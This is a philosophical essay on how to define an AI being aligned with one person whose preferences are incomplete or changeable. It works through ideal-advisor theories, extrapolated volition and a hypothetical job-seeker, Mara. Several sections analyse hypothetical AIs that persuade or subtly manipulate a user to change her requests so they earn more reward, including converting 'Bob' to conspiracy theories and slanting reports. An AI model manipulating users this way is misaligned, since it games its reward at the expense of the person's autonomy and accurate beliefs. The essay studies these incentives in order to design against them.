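The definition also has to specify whose endorsement counts. Suppose Q is a small firm that will close in two years. The present Mara endorses taking the job. An idealized Mara, who has seen the firm's accounts, advises against it. Mara five years from now is glad she went, because she met her closest friends there. The AI can ask the present Mara, but it has to predict what the other two would say, because the idealized Mara never exists and the later one can answer only after the AI has acted.

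### The ideal advisor

Philosophers developed the idealized version as a theory of what is good for a person. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid information about himself and his situation and made no mistakes in reasoning. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids.

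The theory concerns what the informed version of a person wants for the actual person, which may differ from what the informed version wants for itself. An informed Mara has no reason to visit Q's office, because she already knows what she would find there, but she would want the actual Mara to go.

On what Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" views, an advisor who knew what each of a person's possible lives would be like would come to want one of them for her, or any of several that tie for best. This would give us a standard for comparing lives that the person herself can't compare. Rosati attributes versions of these views to Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt. Writing on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and a co-author recommend ideal preference theories as a promising approach because human values are complex and hard to specify.

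One objection is that no single mind could make the comparison. In 1994 David Sobel argued that a person may have to live some lives to know what they are like. But some lives, such as one in a closed religious community, depend on not knowing the alternatives, and an advisor who remembers every other life can't experience one of these from the inside. The advisor could instead live the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that someone who suddenly recovered memories of so many lives could judge them well.

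Rosati raises a related problem about character. Someone needs certain traits to appreciate a life of quiet study and others to appreciate a life of risk, and one person may be unable to have both sets fully. The advisor must have some character, and that character will affect how the advisor compares the lives. If the designer gives Mara's advisor a cautious temperament, the advisor will probably favor P+.

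Even if the advisor can make the comparison, the actual person may have no reason to accept the result. Sobel suggested that an advisor who had known far richer lives might see the actual person's life the way we would see our own after a severe brain injury, and might even think death preferable. The advisor might also have come to hold different values, and Mara could reasonably ask why she should take a job because someone so unlike her would recommend it.

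Defenders reply that most decisions don't require comparing whole lives. Advising Mara about Q requires the contract, the firm's accounts and an honest description of the work. This reduces the problem of comparing lives, but the gap in Mara's preferences remains if those facts don't settle how much freedom is worth.

Second, an AI could use ideal advisors as evidence of what is good for a person, without defining her good as whatever they recommend. It could tolerate some disagreement among them, as we do among doctors. A theory of a person's good may also be vague where the good itself is vague, just as a theory of heaps shouldn't give an exact number of grains. These replies are reasonable for a philosophical theory, but a definition of alignment still needs to specify what the AI should do in the vague cases. If the advisors are only evidence, the definition also needs a separate account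 of what is good for the person.

The third reply would be to count an advisor's judgement only if the actual person would accept it after hearing the explanation. Mara then keeps the final say, but the AI can use only the part of the advisor's knowledge that she can follow.

### Extrapolated volition for one person

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, applies a similar idea to all of humanity. A very capable AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where their wishes agree. For one person, the AI only has to work out her own extrapolated wishes. Arbital's encyclopedia article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* says the AI would imagine her with more knowledge, after considering more arguments, and with a better understanding of herself. The last change may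 include more self-control, which raises the question of which part of her should control the others.

A person who knew themselves better might reject even a strong present desire. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his earlier plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition would not support killing Steve.

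The essay uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation.

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can calculate.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone may not want a banana if he gets one but complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At short distance she would readily agree, at medium distance she would need a long education first, and at long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

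If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should leave the question open rather than guess, and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. This is more cautious than repairing the person's preferences, which always produces an answer. It suits large, irreversible actions better than Mara's job offers, which may expire while the AI waits.

Yudkowsky also suggests treating warnings differently from positive instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. For Mara, a predicted regret could justify the AI in keeping an offer open, but not in accepting one on her behalf. Yudkowsky proposed this rule for humanity as a whole, and later in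 the same essay moved it out of the core design.

According to the essay, a human helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, and should accept Fred's decision if he still disagrees after hearing the argument. But Yudkowsky doesn't think a genie would be helping Fred if it explained why his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted. By that reasoning, a powerful AI might overrule a person who has heard its reasons. The argument is strongest when the wish would kill people, and it gives an AI little reason to overrule Mara about her career.

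Arbital considers what an AI should do when one person's preferences are circular. For example, someone might prefer onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The AI could give them the topping they would pick from all three at once, or the one they would enjoy most. It could let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If their request would depend heavily on how someone explains the circle to them, the AI should go back to one of the other methods.

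These methods can recommend different pizzas. The person might pick onions from the full menu, enjoy mushrooms most, and ask for pineapple after learning that their preferences are circular. This matters little for pizza, where every answer is acceptable. The article reasonably concludes that incoherent preferences don't justify refusing to help. For a more important decision, the AI would need a rule for choosing between the methods.

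The article's general advice is to act where extrapolation gives a coherent answer and leave the rest alone. If extrapolation gives no coherent answer anywhere, the designer has probably chosen a bad method. According to the article, the proposal is far too difficult for a first attempt at building advanced AI and is meant for designers extremely confident that they can align a system with a complicated target.

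### Whether reflection removes incoherence

The hopeful view, stated as a hypothesis in *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, is that any given human's values would converge to some utility function if they had the right time and resources for reflection. One commenter on the essay defends the expectation of coherence by citing money pumps and similar arguments. Someone who sees that her preferences expose her to guaranteed losses has a reason to change them.

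This argument is strongest for circular preferences, but even there it doesn't determine which preferences the person would end up with. The car buyer can break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences.

| Preference she reverses | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| B over A | A, C, B |
| C over B | B, A, C |
| A over C | C, B, A |

Each reversal makes a different car the best. On reflection, she can see that something has to change, but consistency gives her no reason to prefer one change over another. She may have other reasons, such as deciding that looks shouldn't count, but she might instead have decided that speed shouldn't.

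Reflection may not fill gaps like Mara's, which come from her values rather than from missing facts. She also doesn't need to fill them to avoid money pumps, as long as the AI follows the history rule. Reflection can even create gaps. Someone who has always put pay first may discover how much they value free time and no longer be able to rank two jobs they once compared easily.

The job-seeker whose preferences depend on the conversation can notice this and decide to disregard how recruiters open the conversation. But his reflection can also depend on its setting, because the argument he hears first can affect how he judges the next.

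The convergence hypothesis also requires more than coherence, because every course of reflection must end in the same utility function. Even if each course ended in a utility function, different courses could end in different ones, and money-pump arguments give no reason to expect otherwise.

The values a person holds most consistently are also not necessarily the ones that matter most. Another commenter in the same discussion loves their children and likes chocolate. They are sometimes upset with their children and don't want them around, while their liking for chocolate rarely varies. They would want the AI to respect their love for their children as the greater preference, even though it is less consistent. A method of reflection that kept a person's most stable preferences would get this wrong.

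Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, names circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity" as problems for the view that an idealized version of you determines what you should value. Mara's case illustrates the circularity. To decide whether her idealized self should be calmer, more ambitious or more generous, we need to know which of these changes would be improvements, but that is part of what we wanted the idealized self to tell us.

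Yudkowsky tries to deal with this by letting the process revise itself, so that the AI determines whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it determines what Fred wants. The programmers still have to choose a starting process. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting processes might lead to different stable results, though they might all lead to the same one.

The problem of passivity is that people partly create themselves by choosing. Carlsmith argues that we can't always try to approximate who we would become under ideal conditions, and often have to decide now who to be. If Mara would settle her priorities by committing to a job, then before she commits there may be no fact for the AI to find about what she would endorse.

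### Three paths of reflection

Suppose Mara is choosing among P, P+, Q and a teaching post, T. The AI predicts what she would think after three weeks of reflection, during which she spends a week each talking to an aunt who retired poor, a friend who left a dull career, and a teacher. All three are honest, but the first conversation affects how she hears the others, and no order is better than another.

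| First conversation | Mara's ranking after three weeks |
|---|---|
| Aunt | P+, P, Q, T |
| Friend | Q, T, P+, P |
| Teacher | T, P+, P, Q |

Each path ends in a complete and transitive ranking, so it removes the gaps in her preferences. If the AI counts only what she would endorse on all three paths, the only comparison left is P+ over P, which she already made before reflecting. The result is again a partial order, and non-dominance permits P+, Q or T.

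The AI could follow a single path of reflection, and the definition would then give one answer. But each path puts a different job first, so choosing the path amounts to choosing the job. If the AI arranges the conversations, it can decide where Mara works without telling her anything false.

Letting the three predicted versions of Mara vote doesn't help either. Two of the three prefer P+ to Q, two prefer Q to T, and two prefer T to P+. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, whereas Mara's own preferences had gaps but no cycle.

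Some researchers suggest a kind of parliament instead, in which versions of a person from different times and paths can trade as well as vote. Trading helps if the versions care about different things. The version that fears poverty might accept Q in return for a savings plan. But someone has to decide which versions get seats. And if all three care equally about the job and have nothing to trade, the parliament can't reach a decision either.

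Complete agreement also becomes less likely as the AI considers more paths. If each path has an independent 90% chance of ranking one job above another, twenty paths will all agree on that ranking only about 12% of the time. The AI could instead count a preference as endorsed when at least 90% of paths support it. By the same reasoning as in the sum-to-2 test, this threshold rules out circles of fewer than ten options.

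The threshold can still leave gaps in the ranking, which may also not be transitive. If 90% of paths rank A above B and 90% rank B above C, we can be sure only that at least 80% rank A above C. The percentages also depend on how we count the paths. If the AI considers ten paths that begin with the aunt and one that begins with each of the others, it will find strong support for P+.

This method is most useful for finding conclusions the person would reach however their reflection went. If Mara would always reject a job with a dishonest employer, the AI has good reason to rule it out. Yudkowsky likewise describes Fred, who has never heard of AI and whose possible future selves would design different ones. He suggests that some of Fred's present wishes still apply to the design. For example, Fred would not want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips.

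### Endorsement after the fact

We could wait and ask the person whether she is glad about what the AI did, instead of predicting an idealized judgement. This seems to work for Fred. If he gets box A, he will wish he had taken box B, and if he gets box B, he will be satisfied, so only box B passes the test.

Mara may endorse either choice on reflection. Suppose people come to value what their job offers, so that a year at P+ would move her weight on pay to 0.7 and a year at Q would move it to 0.3.

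| Job the AI gives her | Weight on pay a year later | Value of P+ | Value of Q | Job she then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P+ | 0.7 | 5.5 | 3.6 | P+ |
| Q | 0.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | Q |

Whether an AI always chooses P+ or always chooses Q, she sincerely endorses its choice, so her endorsement is little evidence of which job the AI should have chosen.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how people's preferences adapt to what is available, including in oppressive conditions. They distinguish this adaptation from learning. Someone who changes her mind after discovering a fact is better informed, but someone who has adapted to having few choices may not be. A person's later endorsement alone doesn't show whether she has learned or adapted.

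Mara might instead tire of whichever job she gets, so that a year at P+ makes her long for freedom and a year at Q makes her worry about money. She would then reject both choices, which is the same muddle as in Yudkowsky's banana example, but over a year.

Asking Mara afterwards can still reveal some mistakes. If the AI gave her P when P+ was available and she learns this, she can recognize the mistake even after adapting to the job, because she would still prefer P+ at any weight from 0.3 to 0.7. Her answer can also reveal facts nobody knew beforehand, such as that a manager reads everyone's email.

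A stricter test would ask every version of Mara that the AI could have produced. The Mara who took P+ and the Mara who took Q would both reject P, but each would defend her own job against the other's, so the test produces the same partial order as before.

What a person would endorse later can also differ from what she would endorse if she were wiser. Arbital points out that an AI shouldn't just act on what a civilization would think a thousand years later. The AI's actions would influence what people came to think, and by then they might have damaged their own minds while trying to improve them. The same applies to one person over a few years. We need a reason to think a change in her values was an improvement, beyond the fact that it came later.

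### Richer accounts of a person's values

Some recent proposals try to describe what can make a change in values an improvement. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of options contains too little information for this. A person may put her career before her relationships because of ambition or because of pressure from others, and the ranking is the same in both cases. Idealizing the ranking doesn't solve the problem, because deciding what counts as full information requires other judgements. A written list of principles can instead be too vague. If the list just says "be helpful", an AI can't tell from it whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam.

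The paper proposes "thick models of value", which represent what a person cares about, why she cares about it, and how her values relate to one another. It is mainly about aligning institutions as well as AI systems, but parts of it apply to a single person and her assistant.

One of these is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues, who define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely a means to something else. A language model interviews a person about a difficult choice and asks what they pay attention to. One question was how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. People who at first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion came to focus on things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience.

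In this method, participants endorse one value over another by judging that someone becomes wiser by following it in a particular situation. The method collects these judgements in a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a person would give the same judgements after a different interview.

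The method could help Mara with some gaps. Suppose she says in the interview that she wants high pay so that she can afford to leave a bad job. Pay is then a means to freedom, and the AI can help her work out which job would leave her freer over the next five years, which is mostly a question of fact. But if she also wants money to support her parents, she has two values, neither of which is a means to the other, and the gap may remain. Her judgements about which value is wiser could also contain gaps or circles.

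Edelman and colleagues also discuss tests for whether a single step of reflection improves a person's values. A new value may count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should take priority. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect for the other person. On this account, she endorses the change because she can say what the new value gets right that the old one missed.

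This test would reject a change that Mara can explain only by saying she got used to her job. It is less helpful with the three paths, because her aunt, her friend and the teacher may each point out something she had overlooked, so the first step on every path can pass. Requiring good reasons for each step rules out some paths, but those that remain may still lead to different places.

London and Heidari define well-being in terms of what a person is able to do and be. Edelman and colleagues cite this approach as a way to distinguish trivial help from help that advances someone's life plans. Under this approach, whether an outcome advances a plan the person accepts as her own matters more than whether she endorses that single outcome. This could be a reason to favour Q if Mara has a plan that needs free time, but it gives no way to choose between two plans she hasn't ranked.

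Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest training a general assistant to meet people's standards for how a good assistant acts, rather than aligning it to the person's values. Such an assistant would recognize that some choices are hard, help the person make an informed decision, and take no position on which option is best. It would let her values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection without manipulating her. Endorsement then means that people accept these standards. Mara could accept them without knowing which job she wants, so the AI can be aligned despite the gap in her preferences.

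This works best when Mara has time to decide. If both offers expire tonight and she can't be reached, the AI has to choose a job or let both go, and the ideal of a good assistant may not determine which. The standards also need a more exact account of acceptable reflection. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations, and say it is still an open question how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation. Their own approach faces this difficulty, because a language model that interviews Mara about her values also guides her reflection.

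### How endorsement does on the five tests

A person's reflective endorsement determines what an AI should do only if the definition picks one version of the person and one course of reflection. An AI that follows a single predicted course of reflection can usually choose a job for the person. If it requires all reasonable courses of reflection to agree, it will often be left with several permissible jobs. If it relies on the person's later endorsement, it has to act before it knows whether they will endorse the choice.

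This definition is faithful to Mara's clear preferences as long as she would still hold them after reflection. She still prefers P+ to P after all three paths. But the definition also lets what she would want on reflection override what she clearly wants now. This helps in cases like Fred's plan to kill Steve, but is more worrying when the disagreement is about her own life. Limiting the AI to conclusions she would readily accept reduces this risk, but excludes better conclusions that would take her years to understand.

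The AI's choices are consistent over time if it settles on one reflective ranking and keeps to it, but may not be if it follows the majority of paths at each offer. In the example with three paths, following the majority would move Mara from P+ to T, from T to Q, and from Q back to P+, and she would pay the costs of moving each time.

The AI's incentive to change the person depends on whose endorsement counts. If the AI is rewarded when she later says she is glad about what it did, it has an incentive to make her glad regardless of what it did. Fixing an idealized judgement in advance as the standard removes that incentive, but the AI can still influence the result if it chooses how the reflection proceeds.

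Mara can check a prediction of what she would endorse on reflection when it is close to what she already thinks. The AI can give her the facts and arguments it relied on, and she can see whether she comes to agree. If the prediction would take years of education to understand, her disagreement might mean that the AI is wrong or that she hasn't learned enough to agree, and she can't tell which. The designers can't safely solve this by adjusting the method until its answers look right, because according to Arbital, after a dozen attempts the first version to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The AI's conduct is easier to check, because Mara can see whether it showed her both offers, explained how they differed and left the decision to her.

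## Testing a definition against an AI that can change the person

An AI that shows Mara two jobs and answers her questions about them will affect what she wants, even if nobody intends it to. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. So someone with gaps in her preferences is probably easier to influence than someone who knows exactly what she wants. A definition of alignment shouldn't count an AI as more aligned for taking advantage of this.

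### How changing the request can pay

Suppose Mara asks her AI to look for jobs that offer more freedom. On each of five days, the AI gets a score from 0 to 10 for how well it carries out her current request. Such jobs are rare, so a day of searching scores only 4. Polishing her CV is easier and would score 10 a day if she had asked for that.

If the AI searches every day, it scores 5 × 4 = 20. If it spends the first day persuading her to have it work on her CV, it scores nothing that day and 10 on each of the other four, for a total of 40. An AI that maximizes its total score will therefore persuade her, and then do exactly what she asks on the last four days.

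Slow persuasion can still raise the AI's score. The AI scores 30 if persuasion takes two days and 20 if it takes three. Even persuasion that takes 30 days gives the AI a higher score than not persuading if the project lasts more than 50 days, because 10(*h* − 30) is greater than 4*h* when *h*, the project's length in days, is above 50.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context manipulation incentive. It arises when an AI maximizes the sum over time of a reward *R*(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the current situation and *c* is the context, such as the user's latest instruction. The designer includes *c* so that the user can choose the task, but the AI can also affect *c*.

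We could try to balance the two tasks' scores. If a day of CV work also scored 4, persuasion would bring only 16 points. But persuasion would again give the higher total if a day of CV work scored more than 5, so the designer would have to match scores about this closely for every pair of tasks Mara might ask for.

### A model in which the person can change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has situations, actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its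 own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

Any of these reward functions can score any step. For example, Mara's reward function today can score the AI polishing her CV on Friday, even if she will have changed her mind by then. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person might come to have.

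In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at 100. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, then over five steps it earns 50 by leaving him alone and −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't avoid the problem by treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the situation and using one reward function for everything. We would still have to decide which version of Bob should judge each step. The most natural choice is the version who exists at the time, but that is what lets the AI gain by converting him.

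They say an AI influences a person if the probabilities of her future cognitive states differ from what they would be under an inaction policy, in which the AI does nothing. A notion of alignment creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best according to that notion influences her. This definition also covers accidental side effects, which some earlier definitions left out.

### Eight notions of alignment compared

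Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts when a person can change. To apply them to Mara, we also need to know how she would score each activity before and after the AI persuades her. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0, she changes her mind only if the AI persuades her, and her daily scores are as follows.

| Who judges | Searching | Persuading her | Polishing the CV |
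|---|---|---|---|
| Mara now | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mara once persuaded | 2 | 0 | 10 |

Two more of Carroll and colleagues' examples help show where the rules fail. In the first, adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate being one. In the second, an AI can show someone news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first but leaves the person disillusioned with all later recommendations.

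| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Best plan for Mara's five days | Failure in another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Persuade her, then polish the CV (40) | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Persuade her and polish the CV on the other days (40) | Converts Bob, even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Search (20) | Pushes Derek into poetry |
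| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the AI | Search (20) | Pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not influence her | Search (20) | Permits only inaction in most examples |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Search (20) | Shows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | A version the designer selects | Search (20) or polish the CV (50), depending on the version | Pushes Derek into poetry if the designer selects his ambitious self |
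| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Any mix of searching and polishing, without persuasion | Permits only inaction with Bob |

With these numbers, the AI persuades Mara only under real-time reward and final reward. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time use something like real-time reward. Standard RLHF for language models is closer to final reward, because annotators judge an answer after reading it, when flattery may already have affected their judgement.

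Initial reward is unsafe even though the AI gains nothing by making the person easier to satisfy. Derek's AI makes him a poet because he wants that at the start, and keeps him one even though he then scores every step at −10. Initial reward can also lock a person into old preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences and he later lost interest, the AI would try to convert him back. Relearning his preferences from time to time might not help, because once converted he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

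Shortening the AI's planning horizon helps in some cases and hurts in others. An AI that plans only one day ahead has no incentive to persuade Mara, since the reward comes later, but it also ignores the later harm from clickbait. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the AI can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, real-time reward will create an incentive for influence once the horizon is long enough. Mara's case meets this condition, because the AI can earn 10 after the change and at most 4 without it.

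ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means the AI's policy must be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient for all these versions of the person. This is the non-dominance rule applied to the people Mara might become, with inaction as a minimum.

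The rule prevents the AI from persuading Mara, because both versions of her would rather it spent the day working. But it allows the AI to polish her CV for all five days, although she asked it to search for jobs. The persuaded Mara counts as a judge only because the AI could create her. A more persuasive AI could create more versions of Mara, and each would be another judge.

*Constructive Alignment* raises a different objection to ParetoUD, that it would probably recommend inaction in many real cases because inaction always passes. Inaction does always pass, since the rule compares it with itself, but the AI can't choose it if another passing policy is better. Mara's present self gives five days of searching a score of 20 and her persuaded self gives it 10, so both prefer it to inaction. The objection does apply to Bob, because he now thinks that any exposure to conspiracy theories is worse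 than none.

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a ninth rule, or any other formula, will be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 when tired and at 100 when energized. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob. To justify that, they would have to add a judgement about which changes are improvements.

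A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob should give conversion a much lower score if he really objects to it. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each could keep adjusting his scores to outweigh the other's forever.

Their examples are tiny, and they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. The model also assumes we already know how a person's preferences would develop and what it means for the AI to do nothing. For an assistant that manages Mara's inbox, doing nothing could mean leaving her emails in order of arrival or not showing them at all. She could come to want a different job under each baseline.

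### Governing how preferences change

Keeping a person's preferences fixed isn't a good solution either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), which builds on Carroll and colleagues' model, warns that an AI closely aligned with a user's past preferences will become less aligned as the world changes. *Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will influence people and proposes regulating how they do it.

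The proposal divides preferences into four layers. For Mara, these could be a wish for a free evening, the goal of a higher salary, her commitment to being someone who supports her parents, and the value she places on independence. The model tracks her beliefs as well as her preferences. It also separates what the AI does from how the AI presents information and asks questions, because designers can control the presentation directly.

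The AI estimates Mara's well-being over the whole period and tries to increase it. It may use only policies that meet five constraints, which the paper calls meta-preferences.

- Inner coherence: the layers of her preferences should not conflict by more than a set amount over the period.
- Reflective endorsement: at the end of the period, she should not strongly wish that events had gone differently.
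- Bounded influence: her preferences should not move too far from where they would have been under a comparison policy.
- Epistemic integrity: the factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Most of these constraints might fail to stop the AI from talking Mara out of her job search. If the persuasion works, she will be content at the end, so reflective endorsement is vulnerable to adaptation, like any judgement made afterwards. The AI can satisfy epistemic integrity by telling her only true but one-sided facts, and inner coherence by weakening her interest in freedom, since that removes a conflict. Empowerment would protect her if stopping the search meant missing a deadline, but perhaps not if she could resume it next week.

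This leaves bounded influence. Suppose we measure Mara's preferences by the share of the AI's time she wants spent on her CV, which would stay at 0.1 without the AI's influence. If the AI persuades her on the first day and the share rises to 0.9, it will be 0.8 higher than it would have been on each of the next four days. These differences add up to 3.2, so a limit of 1 on the total would rule this out. But the same limit would allow the AI to raise the share by 0.1 a day, because 0 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.

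Another problem with the formula is that it compares averages, so randomness can hide influence. If Mara would otherwise stay at 0.5, an AI could toss a coin and talk her into either 0.1 or 0.9. Her average would still be 0.5, although she would end up far from it either way. Carroll and colleagues' definition would count this as influence because it compares the probability of each outcome.

The total also counts a lasting change again at every step, so a shift of 0.1 uses up a limit of 1 in ten days, even if Mara changed because the AI taught her something useful. A separate limit is meant to control how fast her preferences change, but as written it restricts how far they are from the baseline at each moment. It would treat a sudden jump of 0.3 the same as a gradual move of 0.3 over a year.

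A designer could repair the formula, but choosing the baseline policy to compare the AI with is harder. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an AI tutor with a human tutor rather than with no tutor. It also accepts that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. The designer's choice of baseline therefore largely determines which changes count as excessive.

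The paper leaves the baseline, the measures of distance and the limits open, and describes its constraints as one possible set. It gives designers a useful list of decisions, but they would have to make those decisions before they could use the paper to tell whether an AI is aligned with Mara.

### Leaving different contexts unranked

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the AI rank courses of events by total reward only when they have the same schedule, meaning the same list of contexts in force over time. If the schedules differ, the AI has a preferential gap between the courses of events. In Mara's case, one schedule is "search for five days", and another is "search on the first day, CV work after that".

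In this proposal, the gaps are in the AI's own preferences, whether or not Mara's are complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapt the idea from Thornley's work on AI systems that neither seek nor resist being shut down. Shutdown is a special case of a change of context, in which the new context never provides reward.

If we rerun the example, Mara might keep her request after the AI tries to persuade her, or she might change it without any persuasion.

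| What the AI does on the first day | Total if Mara keeps her request | Total if she changes it after the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 20 | 44 |
| Tries to persuade her | 16 | 40 |

The original AI compared 20 with 40 and chose persuasion. The new AI can't make that comparison because the two totals belong to different schedules. It can compare totals within a column, where searching always scores 4 more than persuasion because persuasion uses up a day of work.

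This removes the reward for persuasion but doesn't prohibit persuasion. If the AI is certain that it can persuade Mara and that she won't otherwise change her request, it has to choose between 20 under one schedule and 40 under the other. It doesn't rank these, so it may choose either. If it decides by coin toss, it will persuade her half the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that such an AI would have no reliable tendency to favour some contexts over others, which is a weaker claim than that it would leave her request alone.

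A designer could add a rule that, when either schedule might occur, the AI prefers a plan that scores higher under every schedule, no matter how the plan affects which schedule occurs. The AI would then search on the first day, because searching scores 20 rather than 16 under one schedule and 44 rather than 40 under the other.

But this rule works only if persuasion uses time or other resources the AI needs for its task. The AI might be able to influence Mara with a slanted sentence in its daily report without losing any search time. Its totals would then be the same in each column whether or not it slanted the report, so the rule would allow the slanting. The job-seeker whose preferences depend on how a conversation opens could be influenced with as little effort.

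The rule can also discourage useful influence. Suppose the AI learns that employers are rejecting Mara because of an error in her CV, and that she would change her request if she knew. If telling her takes time and adds nothing to its score for the search, the AI does better under every schedule by keeping quiet. To prevent this, the designer would have to make informing her part of every task.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale, but they point out that many systems don't need them. A route planner, for example, stops when it finds a route and doesn't represent what its user might ask for next, so it has no incentive to influence later requests. The problem is more serious for general assistants that keep working across many tasks and represent their users as people who can change.

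### Judging the AI by the standards of its role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose another response, which is to judge the AI by the standards of a good assistant instead of the person's preferences. They extend the idea to narrow tools, which could be judged by standards for a good translation or a good diagnosis. A good assistant would also consider other people's interests, for example by refusing to help its user harm them. They think RLHF already works partly like this, because annotators' narrow judgements are evidence about standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness.

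Suppose a reviewer scores Mara's assistant by how a good assistant would behave. The reviewer gives it no points for the day it spends talking her out of the search, or for the CV work she requests as a result. Persuasion then scores 0 and searching scores 20. However, if Mara decides what counts as good assistance, the AI might persuade her to accept a lower standard. The standards therefore have to come at least partly from someone else, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should set them collectively.

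These standards can conflict too. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant respects a person's autonomy but also recognizes that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. Respecting Alice's autonomy seems to support ordering the food, while giving priority to her values seems to support refusing.

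We can apply the small-improvement test to the role itself. Suppose its standards rank neither ordering the food nor refusing above the other. We then improve the refusal slightly by having the AI suggest a healthy meal that Alice likes. If the standards still don't settle the choice, the role has a gap of its own. Such gaps are unsurprising because a role usually has several standards, and Wang argues that pursuing several objectives at once can leave options unranked.

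Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize a similar problem for AI systems that reason about norms, since principles can conflict without any of them clearly ruling out the others. Keeping several defensible conclusions may help avoid dogmatism, as they note, but Alice's assistant still has to order the food or refuse.

Role standards can still make such conflicts easier to handle, because people can agree on an order of priority before a case arises. They could decide, for example, that an earlier instruction of this kind stays in force until the next morning. Alice would know the rule when she gave the instruction, and the AI couldn't change it by talking to her when she was hungry.

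Such an AI would still have to learn Mara's preferences and align with them, because an assistant that ignored them would be a bad one. If she prefers P+ to P, it should help her get P+, and if she came to prefer P after learning more about both jobs, it should help her get P. Where she has no preference, as between P+ and Q, its role as an assistant doesn't override anything she wants.

Following the role of a good assistant can conflict with following Mara's wishes when she has a clear preference about how the AI should help her. Suppose she is tired of deciding and wants the AI to choose between P+ and Q for her. If the AI refuses because a good assistant takes no position on hard choices, it goes against her wishes.

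The standards could make an exception when the person asks for one. But the AI might then be able to persuade Mara to ask, which would let it choose whichever job suited it. Making the standards depend more on Mara gives the AI more to gain by changing her, while making them depend less on her weakens the claim that it is aligned with her in particular. A reasonable compromise is to let her preferences determine what the AI works towards, but set the limits on persuasion independently of her. The AI would then be aligned with her only within those limits.

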